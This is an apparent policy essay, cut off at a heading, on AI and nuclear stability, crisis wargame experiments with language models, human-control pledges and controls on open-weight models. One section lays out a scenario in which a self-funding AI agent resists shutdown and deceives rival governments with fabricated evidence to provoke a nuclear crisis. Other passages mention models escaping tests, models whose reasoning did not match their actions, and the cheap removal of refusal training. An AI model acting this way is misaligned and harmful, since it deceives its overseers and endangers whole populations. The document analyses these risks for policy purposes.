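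Leopold Aschenbrenner takes the opposite view in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. Drones the size of mice might then sabotage nuclear forces from within, and automated factories might build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. His main historical example is the Gulf War, in which a coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years lost 292 people and killed at least 20,000 Iraqi soldiers.

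Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the coalition could win without destroying every Iraqi weapon. Aschenbrenner also cites an Iranian attack in which Israel and its allies reportedly intercepted 99% of 300 missiles. If those missiles had carried nuclear warheads, the three that got through would have caused nuclear explosions.

His claim that superintelligence could produce weapons nobody can yet imagine is stronger. Rendall and colleagues similarly argue against Fearon that a threat that is hard to imagine isn't necessarily improbable. They suggest that people trying to work out whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. Fearon's countermeasures address methods people already know about, and he admits he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders.

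But ignorance about future science is a problem for the attacker too. A government planning a first strike would need to know that its new weapon worked against every target, including any the rival had hidden. Lalwani asks whether a president would trust an AI system to have located every Chinese nuclear weapon. The possibility of unknown weapons therefore supports research and caution more than it supports the belief that a disarming strike will become practical.

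Timing is a more serious problem for Fearon's argument. Pruet and colleagues imagine that AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times faster from 2030. By 2040 the field would have made a century's progress, and the last of the twelve planned American Columbia-class submarines would not yet have gone on its first patrol. The analyst Tom Stefanick, whom Winter-Levy cites, expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years. If his estimate assumes the usual pace of research, a tenfold speedup would fit those 20 years of progress into two.

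A state still has to turn scientific results into working sensors. Pimpale estimates that a country with a sufficient lead in AI would need two to five years to become capable of a disarming strike. Its rival might notice the satellite launches, although the leader could disguise weapons in orbit as data centres, for example. In two years the rival could send more submarines to sea and build decoys, but it could hardly design and build a new class of submarine. Fearon's conclusion is convincing if AI improves gradually or several states have it, but much less so if one state gains a large lead and its rival is slow to react.

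### How AI could protect nuclear weapons

AI also helps the side that is hiding. The Modern War Institute essay suggests that underwater drones could imitate a missile submarine and adjust their sound and other signals as they moved. Suppose four submarines hid among 36 such drones, and an attacker that could not tell them apart could destroy ten of the 40. Its chance of destroying all four submarines would be about 1 in 435.

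AI could also generate false satellite images or disrupt the systems that analyse real ones. But it can help operators of command systems find weaknesses before an attacker does. Scharre and Depp (2026) report in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that work is under way on using AI for the cybersecurity of American nuclear command, though the Pentagon gives nuclear uses of AI a lower priority than planning and intelligence.

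According to the essay, the resulting confusion is likely to have mixed effects. A state that can't tell how many weapons its rival has may build more of its own and spy more aggressively. It may also be less willing to strike first, since it can't be sure of finding all of its rival's weapons.

### When fear is enough

Schelling's definition of crisis stability covers mistaken fears as well as justified ones. Hersman, Younis and colleagues quote his condition that neither side "has or perceives" an incentive to use nuclear weapons first in *Risk Factors of Situational Awareness Technology and Strategic Stability*. A government that wrongly believes its submarines are visible may prepare to launch its missiles on warning of an attack, which will give its rival a real reason to worry.

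Pimpale expects such fears to give states reasons to interfere with each other's satellites, attack AI projects and enlarge their arsenals. Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that no missile shield could stop, is a likely precedent. Fearon reports that Russian concern about American missile defence seems to have contributed to Poseidon's development, even though the existing shield could stop only a small fraction of Russia's warheads.

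RAND researchers warned in a 2018 study of AI and nuclear war, as ScienceBlog reported, that a state may also seek the ability to strike first as a bargaining tool, with no intention of using it. Its rival can see the weapons but cannot tell that the state doesn't intend to use them.

Fearon accepts much of this. He thinks a planned first strike is unlikely and worries more about reciprocal fear in a crisis. He advises making retaliatory forces more robust, which would help whether or not the fear was justified. Pruet and colleagues add that a state is less likely to act rashly if it believes it has time to respond. The Modern War Institute essay also recommends that American officials tone down their claims about AI wonder weapons.

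The argument from fear is stronger than the technical argument because it doesn't depend on AI actually being able to remove a state's ability to retaliate. But it does depend on leaders fearing that AI could, and Poseidon is evidence only of fear of missile defence. Without evidence that leaders fear AI, the argument could justify restrictions on almost any technology that a rival might find alarming.

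### What oversight of AI developers would change

Navies hunt submarines and defence ministries build missile shields, so rules for AI companies would not directly restrict either activity. Testing models before release could even help these projects by giving officials early access to the best ones.

Companies still matter because governments will probably get most of their frontier AI from them, as Miles Brundage argues in the volume by Kreps and colleagues. Pruet and colleagues report that private investment in American AI exceeded $100 billion in 2024, compared with about $140 billion for the Pentagon's entire research, development and testing programme in 2025. A model built to help chemists or engineers could speed up military research even if its developer didn't intend it to.

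Oversight could therefore give governments earlier warning. Pruet and colleagues want careful studies of how much frontier models accelerate science, and a government could require companies to report the results for fields such as undersea sensing. Its navy would have more time to prepare countermeasures. The information would be useful even though OpenAI has an interest in offering it instead of accepting limits. Rules against model theft would also make it harder for a rival to acquire the same research tools. Limits on the pace of AI development, like those in the SAFE draft, would give defenders more time only if all the leading countries observed them.

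The more direct remedies would apply to governments, which could agree to limit missile interceptors, surveillance satellites or the AI computing they devote to military research. Pimpale doubts that a country with a large lead would sign a treaty that mainly protected its rival. But that country would have the same reason to sign that McNamara had for welcoming less vulnerable Soviet forces.

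## Does AI distort human judgement in a crisis?

Well-hidden submarines help to keep the peace only if leaders read a crisis correctly, and AI already affects some of the information that reaches them. In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, the US military received an intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme, and prepared to intercept the ship by force. An analyst at US Special Operations Command had used a large language model to produce the report and had misidentified the cargo.

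Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode that September in CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. Their account relies on four anonymous sources, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). Many decisions lie between boarding a ship and firing a missile, and American forces did not board this one, so Biddle's claim in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (2026) that the episode could have led to human extinction is a stretch. Intelligence agencies also make bad mistakes without AI, as they did about Iraq's weapons in 2002. But the episode suggests that AI errors are likely to enter a crisis through a routine report written far from the president and any nuclear weapon.

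### How a crisis strains judgement

The psychologist Paul Slovic and the security scholar Herbert Lin argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (2026) that existing AI could help to cause a nuclear war. They worry that AI will overload leaders with information, speed up escalation and make human blind spots worse.

AI lets a military collect and analyse far more information than any leader can read, so leaders have to rely on summaries. If an AI system writes the summary, it also chooses what to leave out, and the leader can't see what is missing.

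AI that analyses a warning faster can give a leader more minutes to think. But if both sides use AI to act faster, each faces a quicker opponent and neither gains any time. Kimball (2026), in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, warns that the extra speed may endanger human oversight of both the decision and the plans behind it.

Psychic numbing, which Slovic has studied for many years, is one of the blind spots. People's concern does not grow in proportion to the number of lives at stake, so one death can move them deeply while the difference between two million deaths and three million barely registers. An AI system that ranked military options by expected deaths could give a president precise figures without making the deaths feel any more real. But human staffs also present estimates as numbers, so AI would be adding to an existing problem.

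Automation bias, or excessive trust in machines, has better experimental evidence. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries a national-security identification task. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People who knew a little about AI were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most.

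The participants were members of the public who faced no threat of attack. Still, the result suggests that a short introduction to AI could leave an officer worse prepared than no introduction at all. A head of government who uses a chatbot but knows little about how it works may well belong to the overconfident group.

### Twenty-one simulated crises

Most recent experiments test AI models without human participants. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself. The 21 games lasted 329 turns in total.

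On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do, and then chose an action that didn't have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at once. They had 30 options, from complete surrender, through sanctions and conventional war, to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres.

The best-known result, 95%, appears in the paper as two separate findings. Both sides made nuclear signals in 95% of games, and at least one side crossed the threshold for tactical nuclear use in 95% of games. Each figure corresponds to 20 of 21 games. Accounts differ on which finding they cite. King's College London's headline, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), refers to signals, such as an announcement that a country is considering nuclear weapons. In the same article, Payne gives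 the figure for tactical nuclear use, meaning strikes short of an all-out attack.

The second figure probably overstates how often the models used nuclear weapons. Payne counts every action at or above a limited nuclear strike as tactical use, but two of the higher options are only threats to attack cities. He reports that models made such threats three times before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. If those were three separate games in which no strike followed, nuclear strikes took place in 17 games, or 81%, which would still be a very high rate. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice because of simulated accidents.

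GPT-5.2 played very differently when it faced a deadline. It lost all four of its open-ended games against other models, mostly by holding back while its opponents escalated. With a deadline, it won six of eight games and crossed the threshold for tactical use in every one. Real crises often have deadlines, but an official who had tested GPT-5.2 only in open-ended games would have thought it cautious.

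No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 actions at the nuclear level, which included threats and strikes.

The models' written reasoning was a poor predictor of their actions. In one game, Claude wrote that it might be "under-weighing the risks" of escalation and threatened a strategic nuclear strike on the same turn. A leader who read a similar caveat in an AI system's advice might wrongly conclude that the advice was cautious. But Claude could also show good judgement. In a scenario where the enemy was reportedly about to launch its missiles, Claude noted that the intelligence was uncertain and began by pulling its forces back to their original positions.

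### How the rules encouraged escalation

Payne's rules gave territory to whichever side escalated further, and a large enough lead ended the game. The game ended in mutual destruction only if both sides launched an all-out attack on the same turn. A model could therefore win by launching alone, which a real government would regard as a catastrophe.

The scenarios also encouraged the models to use force. In one, whoever struck first would probably survive and whoever hesitated would face annihilation. In another, backing down would cause allies to defect. Given these instructions, refusing to make concessions may have been sensible, and may be weak evidence of how the models would behave elsewhere.

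When a model took a nuclear-level action, the game had a 5% to 15% chance of simulating an accident that replaced it with a more aggressive one. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that these accidents could only escalate the conflict. A real accident might also stop a missile from launching or delay an order. In both games where GPT-5.2 reached all-out war, it had chosen a less extreme action, which an accident then escalated.

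Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistical conclusions. The scenarios with deadlines also differed from the others in other ways, so the effect of the deadlines is hard to isolate. The experiment is good evidence that a model's restraint can disappear when the situation changes, but weak evidence of how often AI would recommend a nuclear strike.

### Asking for advice 380,000 times

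A second experiment is closer to how governments might use AI. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models to recommend what a state should do. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation and the rest about arms control or the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing the country involved and adding sentences that raised the pressure. Each model answered every prompt five times, giving 380,560 answers.

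In the escalation scenarios, the models could recommend no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or a nuclear strike. Every model recommended a nuclear strike in less than 2% of its answers and a nuclear threat in between 8% and 22%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended a nuclear strike, although its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, had crossed Payne's threshold for tactical nuclear use in 86% of its games.

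Some of this contrast comes from what each experiment counts. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two players made about 31 choices between them. If each choice had an independent 2% chance of being a nuclear strike, the chance of at least one strike in a game would be

1 − 0.98³¹ ≈ 47%.

A model that rarely recommends a nuclear strike could therefore do so at some point in nearly half of long crises. The rest of the gap probably comes from Payne's rules, his scenarios and the different versions of the models.

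The most worrying result for anyone seeking advice is how much the answers varied. All five answers to the same escalation prompt agreed only 43% of the time. For 24% of prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others. DeepSeek's model did this for 42% of prompts. The test used a setting that allows random variation, and a stricter setting might have made the answers more consistent without improving them. Gemini was the most consistent model and also the most likely to recommend a nuclear strike.

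An adviser who asks an AI model only once may get an answer that a second attempt would reverse. Someone who already favours a nuclear threat could keep asking until the model produced an answer supporting it, then show only that answer to a superior.

The models' nuclear recommendations varied more with the country they were advising than with added pressure. They recommended nuclear options in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and in about 10% when advising the United States. Some of this difference may be appropriate, since countries have different nuclear policies, and Jensen and colleagues do not call it bias. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike raised the rate by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and 4.2 for GPT-5.2, but had no significant effect on most models.

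Multiple-choice questions leave out much of what a good adviser would suggest, such as asking for more information, consulting an ally or sending a private message. In a smaller test, the researchers added "None of the above", and the models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation answers. When they did, they usually proposed combining the original options or attaching conditions to them.

### From players to advisers

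Unlike these two experiments, a 2024 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with people, using a wargame between the United States and China that had no nuclear options. They found that models could be more aggressive than national-security experts, and that changes to the scenario altered the models' decisions. Payne adds that the models could not properly account for differences between opponents. Developers have since replaced those models and the ones Payne tested, so these results are more useful for deciding what to test than for describing current AI.

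Small changes in wording can also affect the results. Jensen and colleagues cite a study in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. The models also have nothing to lose in these games. Payne suggests that human restraint may depend partly on fear, which models may not share. Another explanation he considers is that human restraint may be weaker than it looks, since the record of nuclear crises covers only about 80 years.

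The largest gap in the evidence is how people act on a model's recommendations. Payne had models play leaders, but governments say that people will keep making nuclear decisions. Horowitz and Kahn studied people who received advice, but not leaders in a nuclear crisis. A more useful experiment would give officers a simulated crisis, a deadline and AI advice that was sometimes wrong, then compare their decisions with those of officers who had no AI. Jensen and colleagues also call for research on how people and models work together.

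According to Futurism, the wargame researcher Jacquelyn Schneider, who worked on the 2024 comparison, has heard commanders ask for something that could draw on the results of wargames during a crisis. The experiments give good reason not to trust a language model in that role, but they don't show how often a commander would follow bad advice.

### Whether AI could improve deliberation

Leo Keay is more hopeful in *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by RUSI, a British defence think tank. He argues that Payne's abstract games offer limited insight into real escalation. He simulated a war over Taiwan in 2030 and a larger one in 2035 involving the United States, China and Russia. He gave a language model military doctrine, historical cases and lessons from wargames, required it to weigh escalation against restraint, and repeated the exercise hundreds of times.

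In Keay's exercises with the model, countries tended to use nuclear weapons when they were about to lose a conventional campaign, before their survival was at stake. That use usually stayed limited, and the war most often ended in a stalemate, a pause or hard bargaining. Keay says that exercises with human players had similar results. This is weaker confirmation than it sounds, because he had given the model lessons from wargames and it may have repeated them.

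Keay wants AI to map the many ways a war might develop rather than predict how it will end, because strategists have only a few real crises to learn from and tend to trust simple theories too much. Planners could use such a map to find dangerous assumptions before a crisis begins.

Using AI to prepare for crises largely avoids the problem of inconsistent answers. A planner can run a scenario hundreds of times in peacetime, treat the variation as useful information and check anything surprising, while a commander who asks once, with ten minutes to decide, can't do either. The argument for using AI to prepare for crises is therefore much stronger than the argument for using it to make decisions during one.

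In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), Lin had also described possible benefits, including better maintenance of nuclear systems and stronger human oversight. For instance, a tool that looked for evidence against an intelligence report might have caught the mistake about the Chinese ship.

### An AI that draws two countries into war

A catalytic nuclear war is one that a third party brings about between two nuclear powers. Strategists have usually imagined the third party as a smaller state or a terrorist group. *Self-Sovereign AI and Catalytic Nuclear War* (Panda, 2026) suggests that it could be an AI agent that is hard to shut down because it earns enough money to pay for its own computing.

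In one of his scenarios, the agent poses online as an independent expert on one country's missiles. It publishes accurate findings until journalists quote it and a rival's intelligence agency follows it. During a crisis, it posts fabricated evidence that the first country has moved nuclear warheads to a forward base. The rival's analysts believe the claim because this source has never been wrong. The rival thinks it now has less warning of an attack, so it puts its forces on higher alert, which gives the first country a real reason to be afraid.

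An AI agent could have reason to provoke a crisis without wanting a war. Panda describes a scenario in which two governments compete to regulate the computing an agent depends on, so the agent benefits from keeping them occupied with a crisis. It might hire militias along a disputed border or forge messages between the governments. Even if one government discovered the agent, it might assume that the other was controlling it.

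Panda presents this as a possibility that deserves study. For it to happen, the agent would have to support itself, keep up a deception for months and fool analysts who might have capable AI of their own. The OpenAI models that escaped their tests in July 2026 are evidence that an AI system can take harmful actions its developers did not intend, but breaking into a company's computers is much simpler than carrying out such a deception. A government or terrorist group could run the same deception with an ordinary model, and that danger seems closer. In either case, analysts can protect themselves by refusing to treat one source as proof, however good its record.

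### What nuclear powers have promised

Governments have mostly responded to a different fear, that a machine might launch nuclear weapons by itself. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* describes this as unlikely any time soon. Biden and Xi's 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons was important because the two countries had agreed on so little else about military AI, but it was also easy to make because neither president wanted to give up that control.

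Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have made some statement of this kind. The table draws on the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026. The table's last column shows whether a state has also promised to involve humans in preparing the information used to make a decision.

| State | What it has said | Covers the information behind a decision? |
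|---|---|---|
| United States | A human will stay "in the loop" for informing and carrying out the president's decisions (2026) | Yes |
| Britain | Humans will keep political control of its nuclear weapons, whatever use it makes of AI (2022) | Yes, in a 2022 paper with the United States and France |
| France | Humans will control all actions critical to informing and carrying out nuclear decisions (2022, noted again in 2026) | Yes |
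| Russia | Human judgement plays a decisive role, under the highest leadership (2026) | Not explicitly |
| China | Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons (2024) and bear ultimate responsibility (2025) | Not explicitly |
| India | Nuclear decisions will remain under human control (2026) | Not explicitly |
| Pakistan | It supports human control over nuclear use and wants all nuclear powers to endorse it | Yes, in a 2024 international document that it endorsed |
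| Israel and North Korea | No statement listed | No |

These are statements of policy, and no one checks whether states follow them. *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025), from the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI, finds that states have no shared definition of human control. Under an American definition from 2012, a human "in the loop" has to select the target and authorise the attack. A human "on the loop" can stop an attack but doesn't have to approve it. Russia opposes the use of phrases such as "meaningful human control" in treaties because international law doesn't define them.

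A government might also have a reason to break its promise to keep nuclear weapons under human control. The survey experiments in *Out of the Loop Again* suggest that nuclear threats can be more credible when an automated system would carry them out, because nobody can back down at the last moment. North Korea's announcement of automatic retaliation relies on the same logic. The pledges still make it harder for a government to adopt such a system openly, but they were not enough to keep language on human control in the draft for the 2026 NPT review conference.

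### Why a human in the loop may not be enough

The mistake about the Chinese ship broke none of these promises. A human analyst produced the report, human officers read it, and human commanders planned the operation. Each of them could have questioned the report. A requirement for human approval has little effect if the people approving an action all rely on the same bad information.

Pressure can weaken human review of an AI system even when a person checks every assessment. To illustrate, suppose the system is wrong in 5% of its assessments, and a reviewer with plenty of time catches nine errors out of ten. Over 20 important assessments, the chance that at least one error gets through is about 10%. If the reviewer is in a hurry and catches only half the errors, the chance rises to about 40%. If the system also produces three times as many assessments, it rises to about 78%.

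The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, an article from an American non-profit, argues that AI can already influence how officials detect threats, interpret warnings and compare options. It adds that if a crisis moves so fast that officials need AI to keep up, it is unclear what human control means. This resembles Kissinger's worry about leaders who act on conclusions they can't examine, but the problem would remain even if the system gave good explanations, because nobody would have time to read them.

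The article therefore recommends nuclear fail-safe reviews, which are regular, independent examinations of how a country's nuclear systems might allow accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. AI makes it less safe to assume, as earlier reviews could, that equipment mostly behaves as its designers intended and that engineers can test it properly. A modern review would also have to cover the software that analysts use for intelligence, targeting and advice, not only launch systems.

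The experiments suggest several tests for reviewers to run. They could ask a system the same question many times, add a deadline or change the country's name, and see whether its advice shifts towards using nuclear weapons. They could also plant a false report and see how far it spreads before somebody notices. A government can run these tests without a rival's agreement. Keeping the reviewers independent is difficult, because they need access to some of the country's most closely guarded secrets, and the officials who control that access may not welcome criticism.

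Such reviews are already needed. Futurism reports that in 2025 Jon Wolfsthal of the Federation of American Scientists said that, as far as his organisation could tell, the Pentagon had no standing guidance on whether and how to use AI in nuclear command. In March 2026, the head of US Strategic Command, which controls American nuclear forces, described AI as "integral" to its mission, according to Kimball.

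### Rules for armies and rules for companies

Most of these dangers depend on choices governments make. A defence ministry decides whether analysts may use a language model, how much of its output they must check and whether that output can reach a commander during a crisis. The evidence on judgement therefore supports rules for military use much more directly than it supports oversight of civilian developers.

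Developers have some influence, because their training affects how a model behaves under pressure. Even when GPT-5.2 escalated sharply, it tried to limit its strikes to military targets and never chose all-out war. Payne suspects that OpenAI's safety training is the reason, though he can't prove it from outside the company. A government could require developers to test for such sudden changes and report what they find. Panda's scenario gives a stronger reason to oversee developers, since they are best placed to stop an agent from escaping.

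Testing a commercial model would give a government only part of the information it needs. Armed forces add their own instructions, documents and software, and Jensen and colleagues warn that these additions may change how the model behaves. Someone has to test the version that officers will use, and only the government can give testers access to it.

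## Can access still be restricted, and does restriction help?

A government can decide which models its own officers use, but it has much less control over which models everyone else uses. In its discussion of nonproliferation, *Superintelligence Strategy* assumes that states and companies can keep dangerous capabilities away from terrorists and other rogue actors. They can do so only until somebody publishes an open-weight model with the same capabilities, so how much restricting access helps depends largely on how long that usually takes.

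### How far open models trail closed ones

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, estimates that leading open-weight models are four to seven months behind closed models in hacking ability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, covers GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. AISI compared each model's release date with those of closed models that performed about as well.

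The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks that test skills such as cryptography and finding software flaws. The tasks range from ones a data analyst could do to ones that usually require ten years' experience in computer security. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier.

The seven-month figure comes from simulated company networks, in which a model has to carry out a whole attack by itself. One attack has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has few such networks, and because a model that stalls may have the hacking skills but lose track of a long plan. The networks also had no staff defending them.

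The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index of a model's general ability. Researchers can use it to check how long ago a closed model first reached the score of the best open one. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that this lag had averaged four months since January. In October 2025, it had estimated three months.

CAISI (2026), the American counterpart of AISI, and Mozilla have made estimates of their own, and Epoch AI has since added one for hacking.

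| Estimate | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks | 4–5 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Simulated attacks by GLM-5.2 on networks | Nearly 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2's hacking ability | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2's overall ability | 6 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability of the leading open models | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task a model can finish | 4.4 months |
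| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking ability of GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model | 6–7 months |

It isn't clear whether the lag between closed and open models is shrinking. AISI's internal tests had put it at six to ten months through most of 2025, so open models were catching up on that measure, but they had slipped back slightly on Epoch AI's general index. These estimates measure the lag from a closed model's release. Developers use their best models privately before then, so open models are further behind the true frontier than the estimates show, but the extra lag gives nobody outside the company more time to prepare.

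### What defenders can do with a few months

AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders who have access to the best closed models. How much it helps depends on how fast they fix flaws. Suppose, for illustration, that a software company with such a model can fix half of its remaining flaws every three months. It would have 40% of them left after four months and 20% after seven. A hospital that needs a year to fix half of its flaws would still have 79% after four months and 67% after seven. Extending the lag from four months to seven would therefore help the software company much more than the hospital.

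Anthropic tried to use the lag. In April 2026 it gave Claude Mythos Preview, its first model able to build sophisticated attacks by itself, only to selected defenders. These defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's later report on a Chinese rival.

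Finding flaws has proved faster than fixing them. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, by November the security firm VulnCheck had counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, which means about 4% were fixed. The ledger may be slow to record repairs, but a head start of a few months helps defenders much less if most of the known flaws are still unfixed when it ends.

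Capabilities also tend to get cheaper when they reach open models. At list prices, one long simulated attack in AISI's tests cost about $85 with the closed models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. V4-Pro was noticeably worse at the task, but someone could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with a closed model.

### Why nobody can take published weights back

The developer of a closed model can filter, suspend or withdraw it because it runs on computers the developer controls. A downloaded model is a file on somebody else's machine and can run without a connection to the developer. If the developer deletes the original, the copies still work, and their owners can pass them on.

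Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, so some safeguards are in the weights, the numbers that store everything a model has learned. But anyone who has the weights can train the model further and change them. AISI says that people with the weights can often reverse refusal training easily. Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, puts the cost of doing this to GLM-5.3 at about $1,200.

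Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that safeguards have less to block. This is more promising for biology than for computer security. Few people need a model that can explain how to make a pathogen more dangerous, but programmers who fix security flaws and hackers who exploit them both have to find the flaws first.

### Banning open weights

In *Where the Weight Lies*, Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) ask what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether anyone could implement it. The answer depends on whether a government bans publishing the weights or using them, a distinction people often miss.

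Washington's debate in the summer of 2026 was mostly about the use of Chinese open models. Tech Policy Press reports that some administration officials had suggested export controls and other restrictions on these models, in retaliation for Chinese companies' alleged copying of American ones. According to Anthropic's description of the reports, officials were considering whether to stop American companies from using the Chinese models. Dario Amodei pointed out that this would do nothing about misuse, because cyberattacks are unlikely to come from legitimate American businesses. The administration had dropped the idea by September, after the industry's open letter against it.

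A ban on publication makes more sense as a security measure, but Hedlin objects that Chinese companies would keep publishing despite an American ban. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* likewise argues that ending American open releases wouldn't slow China down.

There are options between banning open models and having no rules. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends tiered release, with terms of access that depend on the risk. Tech Policy Press opposes a ban but wants developers of open models to have the same duty to reduce foreseeable risks as developers of closed ones. By contrast, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the White House's voluntary framework reviewed certain closed models for cyber risk but reportedly did not cover open ones. Open models therefore received less scrutiny,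 even though they cannot be withdrawn once released.

### Export controls on models

The United States first applied export controls to an AI model, as opposed to chips, on 12 June 2026. According to Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026), the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including foreigners living in the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

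According to Lawfare, officials worried about a possible "jailbreak", a way around the models' safeguards against hacking. Within days, Z.ai published GLM-5.2 under a licence that lets almost anyone use it, and the city government of Rio de Janeiro released its own open model, built on one from the Chinese company Alibaba. Z.ai marketed GLM-5.2 as offering access without borders.

The legal basis for the order was uncertain. One question, raised in a Harvard Law Review essay, is whether a company has exported anything when a foreigner sends a model a question and gets a reply. The practical effect was worse, since security teams around the world lost two of the best closed models in the same week that a strong open one became available to everybody, including attackers. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* warns that controlling too much can do as much damage as controlling too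 little, and the order looks like an example.

Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks from open models, but only at the right chokepoints, because developers lose control of a model once they publish it. A government can forbid a company to send a closed model's weights abroad and can punish people who steal them, but with an open model it has to act before publication. Cheung and Wang (2026) write in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that the United States had no legal tools for regulating weights that were already public.

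### Controls on chips and copying

Chips are easier to restrict because they are physical objects that few companies can make. Amodei argues that China cannot build more powerful models than the United States without American chips, and that denying it chips is the most direct way to prevent Chinese military superiority. Chip controls also reduce misuse indirectly by slowing the development of open models outside the reach of American law.

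They do much less about a model that already exists, because running a model takes far less computing than training it. Hardware still holds back small groups somewhat. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that the most capable open models can need millions of dollars' worth of equipment to run at full capacity. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer hardware match frontier performance within a year. So a group with ordinary equipment might be about a year behind, instead of four months.

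American chip controls slow Chinese developers down but also give them another reason to publish their models' weights. Webster explains that Chinese start-ups without enough chips struggle to serve customers while training their next model. If they publish the weights, customers can run the model on their own computers. Cheung and Wang likewise see China's support for open weights as partly a response to its shortage of computing power.

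Developers can get by with fewer chips through distillation, which means training a new model on the outputs of a stronger one, because this takes far less computing than developing the same abilities from scratch. Amodei says it can bring Chinese models to within a few months of American ones. In November 2026, an American official quoted in the Reuters article *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* called distillation the main reason the gap had narrowed. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several.

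If the official is right, stopping distillation could lengthen the lag considerably. That would be difficult, because a distiller's questions can look like ordinary use and a company can spread them over many accounts. Nobody can stop distillation from an open model, since anyone who downloads it can produce as many outputs as their hardware allows.

### What Beijing decides

Since the best open models are Chinese, Beijing has more power over their release than Washington does. Webster argues that the Chinese government could stop its companies from publishing weights, so it must have considered the risks of models such as GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 acceptable. China gains users and goodwill abroad from open releases. Officials are probably confident that their control of the internet at home would contain any dissidents who used the models. They may also expect American companies to run into new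 dangers first, which would give China time to hold back its own releases.

China has nevertheless been moving towards controls. In July 2026 officials met AI companies to discuss limits on exporting advanced models, potentially including open-weight ones, according to a Reuters report summarised by the risk-intelligence firm RANE (2026). The options went as far as barring public release. In August, Cheung and Wang described an emerging tiered system in which companies could release basic models freely, but would submit frontier models for a security review and keep the most sensitive ones inside China.

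China published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October. As AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not using them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, and offers simplified licensing for open-source exports. The commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse. *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, a commentary from CNAS (2026), describes the draft as a possible shift away from China's long-standing support for open-weight models.

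The title may overstate what the draft does. The draft exempts every published model, and its simplified licensing suggests that Beijing expects more models to be published. But any licence requirement would let officials refuse before publication, the only point at which refusal works. It would matter a great deal to other countries whether officials used that power to keep dangerous models from everyone or only from China's rivals.

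### The dispute over GLM-5.3

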